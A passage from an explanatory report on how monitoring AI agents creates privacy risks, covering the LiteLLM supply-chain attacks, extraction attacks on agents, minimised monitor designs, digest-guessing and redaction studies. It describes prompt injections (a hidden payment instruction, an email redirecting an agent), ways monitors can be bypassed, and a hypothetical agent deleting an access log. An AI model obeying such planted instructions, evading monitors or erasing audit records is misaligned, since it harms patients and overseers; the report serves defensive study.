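Estimates of the total damage need similar care. *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (SC Media, August 2026) repeated an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. The second number is probably a count of stolen files, not pipelines. The CyberSec Guru reports that CloudSEK analysed roughly 434,000 stolen files, and that another firm, Hudson Rock, examined an archive of 433,909 files and linked part of it to 2,488 corporate domains. One organisation can account for many files, and a file from a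 company's build system doesn't prove that anyone used the secrets in it to break into that company. CloudSEK describes its figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification.

The second theft began on 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). Colleagues quickly noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform, which held a login token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code repositories. The platform needed the token only to let agents propose code changes, but the token had no restrictions. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's access and tokens stolen from two engineers to publish a malicious version through LiteLLM's official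 release process.

That version was on PyPI for about two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the release first appeared, the attacker was already testing which AI models stolen cloud accounts could use. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. LiteLLM said at the time that customers on its private enterprise release were not affected.

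Both attacks collected keys and passwords. Neither is confirmed to have stolen agent traces, but the clinic's traces could still be at risk. Cornelißen notes that the October malware took AI provider keys from the gateway's database. If the same machine also holds the password to the clinic's trace store, a thief can read the traces even after the clinic has removed the malware.

### Access without a break-in

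Insiders can misuse their access without exploiting a flaw or stealing a key. A hospital can see that a clerk opened a neighbour's chart and ask why. It is harder to question a reviewer, because the job is to open traces about strangers and the reviewer can always cite a flag as the reason. The October attack also shows how an outsider can gain an insider's access. Jensen and Wang describe an attacker who used real engineers' accounts to make changes look like ordinary proposals and approvals. Anyone who stole a reviewer's account could read traces just as inconspicuously.

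A company can also reuse traces it collected for safety, for example to train models, with no intruder involved. A hospital's traces record in detail how its clerks work, so a manager may want to use them to compare staff. Patients would probably object to both uses, but the contract may allow them. People will also think of more such uses the longer the traces are kept.

A court can only compel a company to hand over content that the company has stored. But even a company that promises in good faith to delete its records may be ordered to keep them. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

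The files stolen in March did not come with a list of owners. According to The CyberSec Guru, CloudSEK inferred whose they were by combining clues such as machine names and company domains, with further checks because a single clue could mislead. CloudSEK offered the results as a service for organisations to check their exposure, but anyone else with the files could attempt the same inference. Similar methods could work on the clinic's logs even if names were removed. A log entry might show only that an agent wrote to an insurer about a cancer claim at 14:05, but somebody who also had the appointment calendar could make a good guess at the patient.

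### Measuring leaks by what people can see

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting security analysis from the places where somebody can see what an agent produces. Security research often examines an agent's parts separately, asking for example whether its memory is safe. But private data in a well-protected database can still leak through an answer or a tool call that depends on it.

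They describe an agent's work as a sequence. The agent selects private items from a source, puts them into the model's context, runs the model, and exposes some result through an observable channel. In one attempt by an attacker, let *U* be the set of private items the agent selected and *V* the set the attacker can recover from the channel. Across many attempts, one can then measure

- the *any-extraction rate*, the share of attempts in which *V* contains at least one item;
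- the *complete-extraction rate*, the share in which *V* contains everything in *U*.

The team tested four set-ups. Two were agents with a memory of 200 records each, one working with health records and the other on web tasks. The third answered questions from a small document collection. The fourth used tools and could leak data in the arguments it passed to a tool or in tool results it repeated to the user. The team ran each set-up with five commercial models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The attacker sent 30 queries in each of five runs and could see only what an ordinary user sees.

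| Channel | At least one item recovered | Everything recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the two agents with memory | 100% | 100% |
| Answers from the document collection | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Arguments passed to a tool | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The agents with memory leaked everything regardless of the model, while the tool channels leaked in about a third of attempts with some models and in nearly all with others. Selecting more private items had mixed effects. When the document system retrieved four documents at a time instead of two, one model leaked something in every attempt, but the share of complete leaks fell from 21% to under 6%.

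These results come from deliberate attacks. When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for private data from their prompts, the tool channels leaked in at most 6.7% of attempts, and did not leak at all with several models. The document collection and the tool set-up each held only five items, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much a large office system would leak. The comparison between channels is more useful than any single figure.

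The researchers also read 200 of the outputs themselves and found useful private information in 100. A search for exact matches had missed 12 of those because the agent had reworded the information. A filter that looks only for known names and numbers would have let them through.

Huang and colleagues count execution traces among the possible channels, but their attacker had no access to internal logs and had to trick the agent into revealing data. Someone who can open a monitor's log does not need to trick the agent. If the log contains every tool result in full, then *V* contains all of *U* in every run, and the complete-extraction rate is 100% whichever model the organisation uses. Even if a clinic trained its agent to refuse every suspicious request, such a log would still disclose everything the agent read.

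### Why a trace store exposes so much

A full trace brings together data that an organisation otherwise keeps apart. A clinic, for example, might keep charts in a database, an insurer's emails in a mailbox and staff instructions in a file, and an intruder would normally have to get into each. The account takeover in LangSmith was serious because one login could open all of this. The LiteLLM attacks involved a similar concentration of keys, since an organisation that sends all its AI traffic through one gateway has to give that gateway the keys to all its AI providers.

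Many people also have ordinary reasons to open a monitoring system. Engineers look for bugs, administrators check costs, and reviewers investigate flags. In the guardrail case, any of them could have seen a secret that LiteLLM had intended to keep out of the logs.

The copy of a chart in a trace also often lacks the access rules that protect the original. Miggo recommends removing sensitive data before it reaches the monitoring system, instead of relying on the company that runs the system to protect it. The streaming flaw shows that this redaction can fail too, so an organisation would be unwise to give many people access to traces just because redaction is on.

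### Do central logs also catch intruders?

Security specialists have good reason to want complete logs, which help them trace how an attack happened. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that no application built on a language model can be immune to attack, so organisations should treat attacks as normal and prepare to detect them. For each of 14 kinds of threat, they list what a monitor should record. In one example, an agent summarises a web page of product reviews in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to make a payment. An investigator would find it hard to explain the payment if the log didn't also record which page the agent had read and what was on it.

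Much of their list is less revealing than a full trace, however. To detect hidden instructions, they suggest recording each document's source and a digest, a short code that shows whether the document's text has changed. A monitor can check whether fields in tool results have the expected type and length, and count invisible characters to catch disguised text. But they also ask for raw prompts and retrieved content, so their proposal would still create a store of sensitive data. Their list of threats includes tampering with monitoring data and "secondary leakage".

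Jensen and Wang believe that whoever attacked LiteLLM in October used several stolen accounts partly to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit logs. This suggests that the logs made the attack harder, but they did not stop it. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found that the attacker's programs for stealing secrets had run in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the malicious release. LiteLLM did not notice the attack until more than an hour after that release.

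Afterwards, records of the attacker's activity helped LiteLLM reconstruct the attack within two days. In this case, the logs were much more useful for investigating the attack than for detecting it in time. They mainly recorded actions, such as which account changed which repository and when. An organisation can keep records like these without storing any patient's chart. The credential alert that exposed OpenAI's agents in July was a similar kind of record.

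Storing content is easier to justify when the attack consists of text, as with the hidden payment instruction, because every account and permission involved may look normal. Even then, a monitor could read the page when the agent does and keep nothing if it finds no problem. But nobody could later look for an attack that the monitor missed. If OpenAI's monitoring had worked this way, the company could not have searched its agents' old runs after the July break-in.

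## What does a monitor need to see to approve a single action?

An organisation can keep patients' charts out of its monitoring system by never sending them there. The clinic's riskiest step is the last one, when the agent asks to email the insurer. The monitor then has to decide whether to allow the email, and leave a record that somebody can check months later. The simplest way to do both is to show the monitor the whole email and copy it into a log.

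Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, argue that a monitor can approve an action without seeing its full contents. They work at Aurite AI, which builds control systems for companies' agents, and they describe a system that is already running. A monitor needs a few facts about an email to apply a rule such as "this agent may email only approved insurers", and an auditor needs proof of what the agent asked to send to settle a later dispute, but neither needs the email itself. Their method, field-tier minimisation, sets how much of each field of an action may leave the machine the agent runs on.

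The log is their main concern because it is permanent. Each entry is signed and linked to the entries before it, so nobody can change or delete one without detection. This also makes any personal data in the log hard to erase. The usual remedies have drawbacks. If the clinic redacts an email before logging it, an auditor cannot tell what was removed. If it stores only digests, no rule can use the contents. If it encrypts the email, whoever holds the key can still read it, and in an audit that may be the party under suspicion.

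### The clinic's email, field by field

One could classify whole actions, treating every email as sensitive and every calendar lookup as harmless. But an email has both harmless and revealing fields, so a single label would either expose the subject line or rule out checks on the recipient. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore sort fields into three tiers:

- *Policy*: a rule may use the field, and it does not identify a person or record. The monitor receives the value.
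- *Derived*: a rule may use the field, but the value identifies somebody. The monitor receives only a projection, a less revealing value computed from it.
- *Payload*: no rule has a legitimate use for the field. The monitor receives nothing.

Suppose the agent wants to send its two-line reply to Anna Berg, who works for the insurer Northway. Under Oswal and Cadeddu's published email tiers, the monitor would receive the following.

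| Field | Value on the clinic's machine | Tier | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | anna.berg@northway.example | Derived | northway.example |
| Subject | Knee operation date, Maria Lopez | Payload | Nothing |
| Size of the body | 96 bytes | Policy | 96 bytes |
| Attachments | None | Derived | 0 |

The clinic's rule might allow emails to listed insurers' domains if they have no attachments. The monitor finds Northway's domain on the list and approves the email without learning the patient's name. If the agent had attached the whole chart, the attachment count would have been 1, and the monitor would have stopped the email without seeing the chart.

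The projection differs for other actions. For a payment, the monitor sees only whether the payee is on an approved list. For an action on a file, it sees the folder. For a call to a web service, it sees the host name and the general form of the address, with recognisable identifiers replaced by placeholders, so the address of one patient's records becomes "/v1/patients/{id}/records".

Oswal and Cadeddu classified 19 fields across five types of action. They put 11 in the policy tier, six in the derived tier and two (an email's subject and a payment's memo) in the payload tier. The eight derived and payload fields, 42% of the total, never leave the machine in their original form. The six derived fields identify people and records. If the system had classified whole actions instead of individual fields, it would have had to reveal all six or give up every rule that depends on them.

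These figures describe the company's own reference rules, not any customer's. A clinic's agents probably handle more free text, which would leave less for simple rules to use. The system runs only in a few private pilots, and neither this paper nor its companion measures how many harmful actions it stopped.

Mistakes in the set-up mostly reduce what the monitor sees. If nobody has classified a field, the clinic's software does not send it. If the software doesn't recognise the projection it is supposed to apply to a field, it sends nothing for that field instead of choosing a similar one. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) explain in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that if an agent attempts an action nobody has defined, the system refuses it and records only the names of its parameters. The table that stores these names has no column for values, so a careless programmer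 could not save values there.

A malformed email address produces an empty domain, which isn't on the clinic's list of approved insurers' domains, so the monitor refuses the email. If the clinic had listed forbidden domains instead, the empty domain would match none of them and the email could go through.

### The digest and the log entry

Before the clinic's software removes anything, it computes a digest of the complete parameters:

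digest = SHA-256(JCS(parameters))

JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that the same content always produces the same characters in the same order. SHA-256 then turns those characters into a 256-bit code. Changing one letter in the subject line would produce a completely different code, and there is no practical way to calculate the original text from it.

The log entry records the type of action, the decision, the rule that matched, and the digest and size of the parameters. If the clinic and the insurer later disagree, an auditor can compute the digest of a copy of the parameters and compare it with the one in the entry. A match shows that the clinic's software submitted exactly those parameters for approval.

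In the published email example, however, the proof doesn't cover the text of the body, because the parameters include only its size. The auditor could confirm the recipient and the subject, but not whether the 96-byte body contained an operation date or a psychiatric diagnosis. The proof covers attachments better, because the parameters include a digest of each file. The clinic could fix this by adding a digest of the body as another payload field.

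Taking the digest first, over the complete parameters, lets the clinic change its disclosure rules later. If the clinic stops sending the monitor the size of the body, for example, an auditor can still check old and new entries with the same calculation. If the digest covered only what the monitor received, the auditor would need the disclosure rules for each date, and an attacker could interfere with the audit by tampering with them. Oswal and Cadeddu added minimisation to a system whose log already had entries, and the old entries remained valid.

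### Who computes which fact

A monitor that never sees the email must rely on the clinic's software for some facts. Oswal and Cadeddu's principle is that a fact should come from a party that could not lie about it without being found out. They apply this principle differently to three facts.

| Fact in the log | Who supplies it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the parameters | The clinic's software | Only the clinic has the parameters |
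| Definition of the action: its fields and their tiers | The monitor's server | A false definition from the clinic would look exactly like a true one |
| Disclosure rules actually applied | Both compute a digest of the rules, and the server compares them | A difference reveals outdated software or tampering |

The comparison in the last row addresses a fault that had already occurred. The company's Python software kept its own copy of the tier table, which came to differ from the original. Each side followed its own table correctly, so neither would have detected the mismatch. The company now generates the tables for its server and main client software from one declaration, but the version for a second programming language still lacks some of the safeguards.

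The clinic could still submit a false digest. Oswal and Cadeddu reply that it would be forging evidence about itself, but people who have done something wrong often want to do that. A better safeguard is that the clinic's software has to submit the digest when it asks for approval, so the clinic cannot change it after discovering that the agent made an honest mistake. Somebody who planned the misconduct in advance could still submit a false one.

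The clinic's software also computes the projections, so an attacker who controlled it could report Northway's domain and send the email elsewhere. Oswal and Cadeddu say their design does not defend against this. A zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could tie the projections to the digest, but they have not built one.

The design offers some protection when an attacker misleads the agent without taking over the software. If a hidden instruction in an insurer's email leads the agent to write to a criminal's address, the software still reports the true domain, and the monitor refuses. But an agent that can run its own code might bypass the software and contact the mail server directly. The clinic could prevent that by sending all mail through a separate gateway that checks that each message has an approval and that its recipient matches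 the approved one.

### A cap on what the clinic discloses

The monitor blocks any action that no rule permits, but this doesn't limit how much data it receives while deciding. For example, an administrator might move the subject line from the payload tier to the policy tier to test a new rule. The monitor would then receive the subject of every later email. No email would fail, so nobody at the clinic would have an obvious reason to notice.

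This became more likely when the company let customers define their own actions. Before that, the tier table was part of the software that customers installed and could review. Now the server sends it to agents while they run, so a change in the administrator's console takes effect immediately.

The clinic can fix this by setting a cap on its own machine, which lists fields that the software must never send, even if the server's table allows them. The cap can only reduce disclosure, so a mistake in it cannot expose more data than having no cap would. It may stop some rules from working, since a rule about subject lines could not match if the cap withheld them.

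The cap is off by default because Oswal and Cadeddu think a flexible system would be of little use to customers who had to restrict it before it worked. They have no evidence of how many customers turn the cap on. A clinic whose monitor belongs to another company has a strong reason to turn it on, because otherwise that company's server controls what data leaves the clinic.

### What the projections still reveal

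The first version of the folder projection kept a file's whole path and replaced only the parts that looked like identifiers, such as a string of digits. It failed when the company tested it on a record called "patient-record-778812", returning the name unchanged because the number was part of a longer string.

A test caught the mistake by searching for the patient's number in everything the software was about to send. A test that checked only the fields that weren't supposed to contain the number could have missed it. The company then changed the projection to drop the last part of the path, so a rule can no longer distinguish a spreadsheet from a scanned letter in the same folder. Oswal and Cadeddu accepted this limitation and concluded that removing a whole component is safer than trying to clean it.

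The new version still cleans folder names, but if a clinic named a patient's folder "patient-record-778812", the published method would apparently leave that name intact too. A username in a web address can also survive, because the software recognises identifiers by their usual formats, not their meaning. A clinic would have to check its own naming habits before relying on these projections.

Sometimes the projection itself reveals the sensitive fact. The domain an email is sent to reveals far more when it belongs to a small addiction clinic than when it belongs to a large insurer. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an internet standard for signed digital credentials, warns that a vaccine certificate from a drug rehabilitation centre may reveal a substance use disorder through the centre's name alone. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that they have no solution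 for a web service whose name gives away a medical condition, since a rule about which services an agent may use has to refer to the service.

For email, the clinic could use the same kind of projection as for payments and send the monitor only "approved insurer: yes". The monitor would receive one bit instead of a name, but it would depend on the clinic's copy of the approved list and could not detect that someone had added a criminal's domain to it.

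Individually harmless facts can also reveal more as they accumulate. Over several months, the domains show which organisations the clinic deals with and how often. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) treats this accumulation as a central privacy problem for agents. Fixed tiers also cannot treat a field differently for different recipients. Oswal and Cadeddu say they haven't needed such distinctions so far, but expect to. The clinic would need them once its agent wrote to both insurers and patients' employers.

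### Guessing what a digest hides

Although SHA-256 can't be reversed, anyone can compute the digest of a guess and check whether it matches. This works better when there are fewer plausible guesses. The published formula doesn't mix in a salt (a random value the attacker doesn't know) or a secret key, either of which is a common defence.

Suppose the clinic has 5,000 patients and its agent uses 20 standard subject lines, each with the patient's name. There are then only 5,000 × 20 = 100,000 possible subjects. The monitor already has the insurer's domain, the size of the body and the number of attachments, so the only other unknown is which of the insurer's addresses the agent used. With ten possible addresses, there are a million combinations, and an ordinary laptop can compute all their digests in about a second. A match would almost certainly be correct, because two different inputs practically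 never share a 256-bit digest.

The log also records the size of the parameters, which makes guessing even easier. If an attacker knows the length of everything else, the total reveals the length of the subject, which rules out many patients' names before the attacker computes anything.

The subject line never reaches the monitor, but someone with a patient list can use the digest to test who the email was about. This weakens the claim that payload fields stay on the clinic's machine, because someone can use the log to confirm a good guess about the values even though the values themselves stay there.

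The attack becomes harder if the agent writes a different subject each time. But an attacker could use a language model to generate likely wordings, and even 10,000 for each patient would give only 50 million candidates, which would take less than a minute to check at a million per second. Attachments offer better protection, because an attacker would need an exact copy of each file to compute the right digest. The clinic's shortest and most routine emails are therefore the easiest to guess.

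The attacker also needs a list of patients. Somebody outside the clinic may not have one, but a curious employee or an intruder who had stolen the appointment calendar might. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in draft guidelines on anonymisation that the same data can be anonymous to one holder and identifiable to another. The people who might identify somebody include rogue employees, colleagues and cybercriminals, and the risk typically grows over time (EDPB, 2026), which is a particular problem for a log designed to last for years.

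Regulators have warned about digests for some time. *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019), a joint paper by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), tells organisations to consider how predictable the original data is and what other information someone could link to it. The US Federal Trade Commission sums up its position in the title of *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024).

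The EDPB's July 2026 guidelines on blockchains, which are shared permanent ledgers, are more specific. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that the board considers digests without a salt or key generally insufficient on a public blockchain. The warning is still relevant to the clinic's log because, although the log has far fewer readers, it is equally hard to delete and is meant to give outside auditors something to check.

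### Salts, keys and auditors

With a salt, an attacker who guessed the email correctly would also have to guess the random value. Fett and colleagues require a fresh salt for every value and recommend at least 128 random bits, which gives too many possibilities for anyone to try. Salts also prevent identical parameters from producing the same digest, which would show anyone reading the log that the agent did the same thing twice. A salt doesn't hide the recorded size, so the clinic would have to round it or leave it out.

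Adding a salt means the auditor can't check the log without the clinic's help, because the clinic has to supply the salt. Without one, the auditor could rebuild the parameters from the insurer's copy of the email and check the log independently. A clinic with something to hide could say it had lost the salt, and nobody could then prove what the digest covered. To guard against this, the clinic could deposit its salts with an independent party, or its contract could treat a missing salt as a failed audit.

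The clinic could use a single secret key to derive a different salt for each entry, since one key is easier to store than millions of salts. In a dispute, it would hand over only the salt for the entry in question, because an auditor who had the key could test guesses about every other email in the log. The clinic would still have to guard the key carefully, because anyone who stole it could do the same.

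Fett and colleagues' standard uses a separate digest for each field that the holder may want to hide. If the clinic did the same, it could prove who received an email without revealing the subject. Oswal and Cadeddu use a single digest, so the auditor must see every field to check any of them. Separate digests take more space, and their number can reveal information if some fields appear only in certain cases. The standard recommends adding dummy digests when that is a risk.

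A clinic should decide whether to salt its digests before it starts the log. Changing a field's tier later doesn't affect how digests are calculated, but adding a salt does, and only for new entries. Anyone with a copy of the log could still try to guess the values behind the old digests.

### What a rule can catch, and what requires reading the text

The monitor approved the email to Northway based on three facts. It would also have approved an email of the same size that gave another patient's operation date or mentioned Maria Lopez's depression. Rules about domains and attachments can't detect either error. A language model reading the email might, but to catch some errors it would also have to read the chart.

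| What goes wrong | Fixed rule using projections | Language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to an unapproved company | Catches it | Can catch it, but clever wording may mislead it |
| The agent attaches the chart | Catches it if the rule forbids attachments | Can catch it |
| The email mentions the patient's depression | Misses it | Can catch it from the insurer's request and the reply |
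| The email gives another patient's operation date | Misses it | Needs the chart too |
| The patient has withdrawn consent | Misses it without a record of consent | Needs the same record |

Where fixed rules apply, they give the same answer every time, an auditor can read them, and hidden instructions can't make them allow an unapproved domain. They can still raise false alarms, for example when the clinic starts working with a new insurer and nobody has updated the list of approved domains.

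Rules can catch more if they cover the whole session instead of one action. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor called C-Trace that labels each message and tool call with the kinds of data it contains and the purpose it serves. C-Trace applies four rules based on the EU's data protection law. For example, it blocks a marketing email unless the application has already recorded the customer's consent, even if the customer says in the chat that they consented yesterday.

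The tests of C-Trace covered shopping, airline, medical and banking agents, with 400 dialogues per agent designed to provoke violations. Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data, checked one event at a time and missed nearly all the consent violations. C-Trace blocked every violation when its labels were perfect, which mainly confirms that the rules worked as written. Randomly removing 10% of the labels let through up to 12% of the violations of a given kind, and removing half let through up to 60%. Wrongly adding labels at a 10% rate made C-Trace flag up to 16% of harmless dialogues.

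The rules therefore depend on software that can label free text. That software needs access to the messages, and C-Trace records every event it observes, including those it blocks. The labels are also broad. In the medical test, the rules put all health information in one category that the agent could use for treatment, so they could not have distinguished an operation date from a note about depression.

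Simply blocking sensitive data is not a solution. In the same tests, a keyword filter stopped 98% of ordinary requests to the banking agent, because opening an account requires a date of birth and an identity document.

In Xie and Li's OCELOT, a language model on the user's own machine labels the private details in a proposed message and suggests a less revealing version, but it does not make the final decision. A fixed program checks the labels, estimates how much the message would help somebody infer a secret, and subtracts that amount from a budget for the whole task. The program applies worst-case assumptions to anything the model failed to label, so an attacker who tricks the model should cause an unnecessary restriction more often than a leak.

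The program measures the cost in bits and requires that

cost₁ + cost₂ + … + costₖ ≤ *B*

where *k* is the number of messages and *B* is the budget. Each bit can double an attacker's best chance of guessing the secret. For example, if the secret is which of 1,024 patients an email concerns, the attacker starts with a chance of 1 in 1,024. A budget of three bits would limit that to 1 in 128, provided the program estimates the costs correctly.

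Xie and Li report that no run exceeded its budget in 22,585 tests, and that the system made tasks take 18% longer. The first result follows from the program's rule of refusing any message that would exceed the budget. The budget protects the patient only if the estimates of how much each message reveals are accurate, and Xie and Li had to derive those estimates from experiments. An attacker who knew more about the clinic than the experiments assumed might learn more than the budget allows.

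A clinic could combine these approaches by running a fixed rule on every email and a small language model, on its own machine, on emails sent outside the clinic. The model would compare the reply with the insurer's request and report only whether the reply contained health information that the insurer had not asked for. The outside monitor would receive that answer as one more projection, along with the domain and the attachment count. If the model failed to answer, the monitor could hold the email for the clerk, who is already allowed to read it. The small model would make more mistakes than the best commercial ones, but the patient's chart would stay in the clinic.

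## Can transcripts be stripped of personal details and still reveal misbehaviour?

A projection can replace a single field such as an email address, but most of the clinic's trace is free text, including the insurer's message, the chart notes and the agent's reasoning. Some failures, such as an email that mentions the wrong patient, appear only in this text. The clinic could redact it, using software on its own machine to remove personal details, before an outside monitor reads it. Whether this works depends on how many personal details the software misses and how much evidence of failures it removes.

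### Ways to redact free text

The simplest redaction software looks for patterns. An email address has an @ sign and a domain, and a policy number might always have two letters and eight digits. But names and street addresses have no fixed form. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) found that redaction by patterns alone caught every email address but missed every personal name.

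A trained detector learns from labelled examples to recognise names, places and organisations from the surrounding words. Adding one cut the share of missed names to 12.3%. Patterns are still useful for local formats. 79.8% of employee numbers were missed until the researchers wrote a pattern for them, and then none were. A clinic could write one for its chart numbers.

A language model can also rewrite a passage, turning "the woman who runs the town's only bakery" into "a patient". This removes clues that a detector would miss, but it can change the evidence. Agyemang and colleagues found that their rewriting model sometimes invented details or dropped technical ones, and an automatic check rejected 16.5% of its rewrites on the hardest texts. A rewritten trace may therefore not show what the agent wrote. Masking replaces only the marked details.

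The software also has to choose what to put in place of each detail. If every name becomes "[NAME]", nobody can tell who is who. Consistent placeholders solve this by using one label, such as "Patient_1", for every mention of the same person. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, compute each label as

label = HMAC(*k*, type and value)

where HMAC is a digest that mixes in a secret key *k*. The same name gets the same label throughout a session, and a new key for the next session produces a different label. Nobody without the key can test guesses against the labels, as they could with the unsalted digests in the clinic's log. Developers already use consistent replacement on real agent traces. *TrajLong* (2026), which describes how to prepare such traces for training models, applies it to repeated values so that references survive across messages and tool calls.

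How well agents can work from redacted transcripts depends heavily on the labels that replace private values. Xia and Park gave four models 200 tasks involving files and commands. The models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks from raw transcripts, but only 2.5% when generic labels replaced the private values. With ordinary typed placeholders, they completed 20.5% to 38.5%. With SlotGuard, which also keeps file extensions and harmless parts of folder names, they completed 89.5% to 100%. A monitor may do better with generic labels because it doesn't have to carry out the task, but that can't be assumed.

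### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI (2026) released a free detector called Privacy Filter in April. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the clinic could redact a trace on site before sharing it. The model uses the words on both sides of each token to decide whether the token belongs to one of eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

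On a large benchmark of invented texts in several languages, Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it marked was personal. OpenAI combines the two figures into a score of 96%, which rises to 97.4% after correcting errors in the benchmark's labels.

The model did much worse on a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions. It found 79.5% of the personal details, and only 41.4% of what it marked counted as personal. The second figure is low partly because the dataset treats only the questioner's own details as personal, so the model would lose marks for masking a relative's name, even though a clinic would want that name masked. Training the model on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised both figures to about 96%. A clinic could probably get a similar improvement, but it would first need someone to label the personal details in its own records.

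Privacy Filter also relies heavily on nearby words. It found 91.9% of phone numbers that came just after a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 31.8% of phone numbers and 21.4% of addresses that appeared on their own. Database results in a trace often consist of bare values, with the column names some distance away, so they may be harder to redact than the text of a letter.

In OpenAI's example, a business email about a product launch, the filter masks the sender's name, phone number and the launch date. In the clinic's trace, it might mask the operation date, which the monitor most needs to check. OpenAI warns that excess redaction in medical and other sensitive work can remove context needed for auditing. But none of the filter's eight categories covers diagnoses, so a note about depression would stay readable. This would help a monitor notice that the agent had disclosed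 the depression, but anyone who worked out the patient's identity would learn about it too.

By default, the filter gives every person the same label, so the patient, the mother and the insurer's clerk all become "PRIVATE_PERSON". Its detailed output lists each item it found and where, so a programmer could number the labels to tell people apart. The company says the filter is not an anonymisation tool. It also protects only the text that passes through it. In LangSmith, a flaw let streamed answers bypass customers' redaction.

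### How much redaction misses and how much it destroys

A detector can find every name and still leave a secret in the text. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) therefore tested whether a reader could still infer particular facts after redaction. They broke 514 real texts down into 8,053 facts that a reader could infer. The texts were 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. An Enron employee's email about financing for an apartment complex, for example, yielded ten facts. They also wrote 187 confidentiality policies and marked which facts each one protected.

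A redaction method then had to remove the protected facts and keep the rest. A language model judged which facts a reader could still infer, and its error rates were below 3% in the team's checks.

| Method | Protected facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, across 11 models | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| One rewrite by GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Two rewrites by GPT-5-mini (most removed) | 80.9% | 37.6% |
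| Two rewrites by Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 75.8% | 44.4% |

The last row is encouraging for a clinic that wants to redact on its own machines, since a small model came fairly close to the best. But even the most thorough method left about a fifth of the protected facts in place and destroyed more than 60% of the harmless ones. Jeon and colleagues did not test whether the lost facts would have mattered to a monitor. Many facts in a trace are irrelevant to misbehaviour, so the loss might do little harm, or it might remove the one fact that shows the agent wrote to the wrong person.

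Agyemang and colleagues compared eight ways of protecting requests to an outside model. Four of them answer easy requests with a small local model, mask details, rewrite the text, or randomly change words to obscure what remains. The other four rely on special hardware, encryption, or splitting the computation between machines, and the team only simulated three of these. The test used 1,300 invented samples with 4,014 labelled details. A detail counted as leaked if the outgoing text still contained it or a fragment of it at least four characters long.

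| Method | Personal details | Passwords and keys | Indirect clues to identity | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Patterns and a trained detector | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| The same, plus rewriting | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| The same, plus answering easy requests locally | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from not sending the text, rather than from redacting it. The local model answered 94.4% of the requests containing personal details. The clinic could do the equivalent by running the monitor on its own machines.

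Indirect clues are phrases such as "the CFO whose wife works at the competitor". Counting fragments measures these clues poorly, so the team used a small model to judge whether each of 20 texts identified the person. The model flagged 95% of the texts as identifying before redaction, 95% after masking and 100% after rewriting.

The team also tested how redaction affects the text's usefulness. A small model answered each request twice, once from the original text and once from the masked version, and a model acting as judge chose the better answer. The judge chose the answer based on the original 78% of the time when personal details were masked and 80% of the time when passwords and keys were masked, with 50 samples each. A judge from a different model family chose it 75% of the time, but on only 20 samples, so the true figure could plausibly be about 53% to 89%. The models had three to four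 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones.

The experiment measured the quality of answers, so it doesn't show that a monitor would also make worse decisions three times out of four. An answer that uses somebody's name and job is more specific, and so better. A monitor has to decide whether the agent did something wrong, and losing the name might make no difference to that decision or might make it impossible.

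### The wrong chart and the deleted log

Suppose an insurer is entitled to a copy of Maria Lopez's chart, but the clinic's agent sends the chart of another patient, Marta Lopez. In a separate run, the agent deletes the log of who has opened which chart.

| Version of the trace | Wrong chart | Deleted log |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Insurer asks about Maria Lopez; agent sends Marta Lopez's chart | Agent deletes the access log |
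| Every name masked | Insurer asks about [NAME]; agent sends [NAME]'s chart | Agent deletes the access log |
| Consistent placeholders | Insurer asks about Patient_1; agent sends Patient_2's chart | Agent deletes the access log |

When all names are masked, the wrong chart looks the same as the right one. Consistent placeholders, which replace each name with the same label throughout, keep the mismatch visible without revealing either name. The deletion is visible in all three versions because the evidence is an action on a file, and neither the action nor the file is a personal detail.

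*The Oversight Gap* (2026) proves a limit that explains the difference. Let *P*₀ be the probability distribution of the traces that harmless runs produce, and *P*₁ the distribution for runs with a violation. For any monitor that reads a single trace,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁)

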